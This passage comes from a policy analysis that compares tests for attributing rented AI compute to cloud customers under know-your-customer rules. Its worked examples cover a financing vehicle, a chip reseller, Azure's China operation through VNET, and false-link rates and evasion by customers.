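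If A sold some shares and dropped to 45 percent of L's votes, CFIUS would probably still find that A controls L, because thousands of small investors hold the rest. But under the stepwise test, there would be no link between A and L.

The ownership step could cover some of these cases by counting only the votes that shareholders actually cast. If shareholders cast 80 percent of L's votes at its last general meeting, A's share was:

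45 ÷ 80 = 56 percent

Many listed companies publish these figures, so the provider would not have to guess at A's influence. But turnout varies from year to year, so a founder close to the threshold could move in and out of the group. Averaging turnout over three years would make this less likely.

### The financing vehicle and the reseller

Developer M owns 20 percent of a vehicle that owns a data center with 1,000 H100s, and M rents all of them. An investment fund owns the other 80 percent. The fund also owns 80 percent of a second vehicle of the same size, which rents all its chips to one of M's competitors.

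The ownership test attributes both vehicles to the fund, for a total of 31,680,000 TPP, although the fund doesn't train anything. It attributes nothing to M. The accounting result depends on a judgment about which decisions most affect the vehicle, as it did for Meta. Under CFIUS the fund has control, and M might have it too if its contracts let it run the site.

All of these tests depend on who controls the vehicle. The declaration in the stepwise test is based on who uses the chips. M rents 1,000 chips, so it has 15,840,000 TPP. Its competitor has the same amount, and the fund has none. The provider doesn't need to decide whether M controls the vehicle. Chips that nobody has rented would count toward the vehicle and whoever controls it.

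A reseller raises the same issue. R is an independent company that rents 1,000 H100s from a large cloud provider. It sublets 400 of them to S and 30 each to 20 unrelated start-ups. S rents another 500 directly from the provider.

Under all four tests, R and S are separate companies, which is correct. But without R's declaration, the large provider sees one customer with 1,000 chips and another with 500. It would run closer checks on R, which uses none of the chips, and not on S, which has 900 chips in total (14,256,000 TPP). With the declaration, it counts R's 400 chips toward S and runs the closer checks on S. Each start-up has only 475,200 TPP and needs no more than an identity check.

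A test that treated business ties as control could badly overcount S's compute here. Suppose S provides 40 percent of R's revenue and buys 5 percent of R's voting shares. The Federal Reserve's presumptions would treat S as controlling R, and S's total would rise from 900 chips to 1,500, including 600 that other companies use.

The test's main weakness is that it relies on R's honesty. A reseller that wanted to help S could list S's 400 chips under six shell companies with fewer than 76 each. i2Coalition objected that the 2024 proposal ignored how access to customer information works in the market, and a provider at the top of a chain of resellers may have no dealings with the final users. The duty to check S would therefore have to fall on R, as the 2024 proposal intended for foreign resellers, and the regulator would need the power to inspect R's records.

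### Azure in China

Shanghai Blue Cloud, part of the Chinese data-center group VNET (formerly 21Vianet), runs Microsoft's Azure cloud in mainland China and signs the contracts with customers. Microsoft licenses the technology to VNET and describes the Chinese service as physically separate from its global cloud.

Microsoft's arrangement with Blue Cloud looks a little like a VIE, because a foreign company takes part in a restricted industry through contracts with a licensed Chinese one. But the contracts seem to give Microsoft much less control than VIE contracts would. VNET includes Blue Cloud in its own accounts, so the accounting test attributes Blue Cloud to VNET. VNET is a Cayman Islands company that uses VIEs, and Blue Cloud sits below one of them. Tracing share ownership up from Blue Cloud therefore ends at Chinese nominees, not at VNET or Microsoft.

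CFIUS's definition leaves more room for argument, since it covers contracts that give power over important matters. Microsoft supplies the software the whole service depends on, so a threat to withdraw it would give Microsoft a lot of influence. But many companies would struggle without a supplier's software, and few people would say that the supplier controls them.

The stepwise test's consolidation step links Blue Cloud to VNET. The provider then asks whether the licence lets Microsoft choose Blue Cloud's directors, set its spending on compute or decide what runs on its machines. A licence to use software and receive technical support gives Microsoft none of these powers. If the contract also let Microsoft appoint the managers or approve server purchases, the test would link Blue Cloud to Microsoft.

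Keeping Blue Cloud separate from Microsoft seems right on the known facts. Treating it as part of Microsoft would give a Chinese-run data center an American parent, which could mislead anyone trying to answer the country question. It would also barely change customer totals, because most of the chips would count toward the customers who rent them.

The separation does make it harder to add up those customers' compute. Suppose a Chinese carmaker rents 5,000,000 TPP from 21Vianet in China and 8,000,000 TPP from Microsoft in Singapore. Its total is 13,000,000 TPP, but each provider sees only its own part, even though both sell a service called Azure. Even if the carmaker's own subsidiaries were grouped correctly, someone would still have to collect totals from both providers, and a Chinese operator might not be willing or allowed to report its customers to an American regulator.

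### Errors and evasion

A fairly accurate test could still make many false links, because most customers have no hidden connection. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 customers, 20 of whom have an undisclosed link that matters. If the test finds 16 of those and wrongly links 2 percent of the other 980, or about 20 customers, more than half of the links it finds would be wrong.

These numbers are invented, and no good real figures exist. Based on them, a provider probably shouldn't cut off a customer just because the test finds a link. A false link does little harm if it leads to a few more questions and the customer can correct it, but it is far more harmful if it leads to a refusal of service or a report that the customer is secretly Chinese. A rule could therefore let the provider decide on its own to group customers for closer checks, but require a regulator's decision before a disputed link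 leads to anything worse.

Some customers will lie. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Washington think tank ITIF questioned whether identity checks would stop a sophisticated attacker such as Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state. Volt Typhoon used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. ITIF also worried that the paperwork would draw resources away from finding attacks.

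The comparison with hackers is only partly apt. Someone who breaks into a power company's network needs very little compute. A group that wants to train a large model has to rent hundreds of chips for weeks, which leaves bills and bank records. A false declaration would have to stay consistent with those records throughout the rental. A well-prepared group could do that with a nominee who has signed nothing, a separate bank account and local engineers. The stepwise test would probably miss such a group, as would the other tests in the table unless an investigator had another source of information.

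Honest customers may go elsewhere. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identification requirement in the 2024 proposal despite its limitations. But they advised against monitoring AI models until allies had agreed to adopt complementary rules. Requiring customers to show private contracts could also push them toward foreign providers. L's managers might not mind showing W's proxies to an American cloud company, but they would have a reason to prefer a competitor that didn't ask for them.
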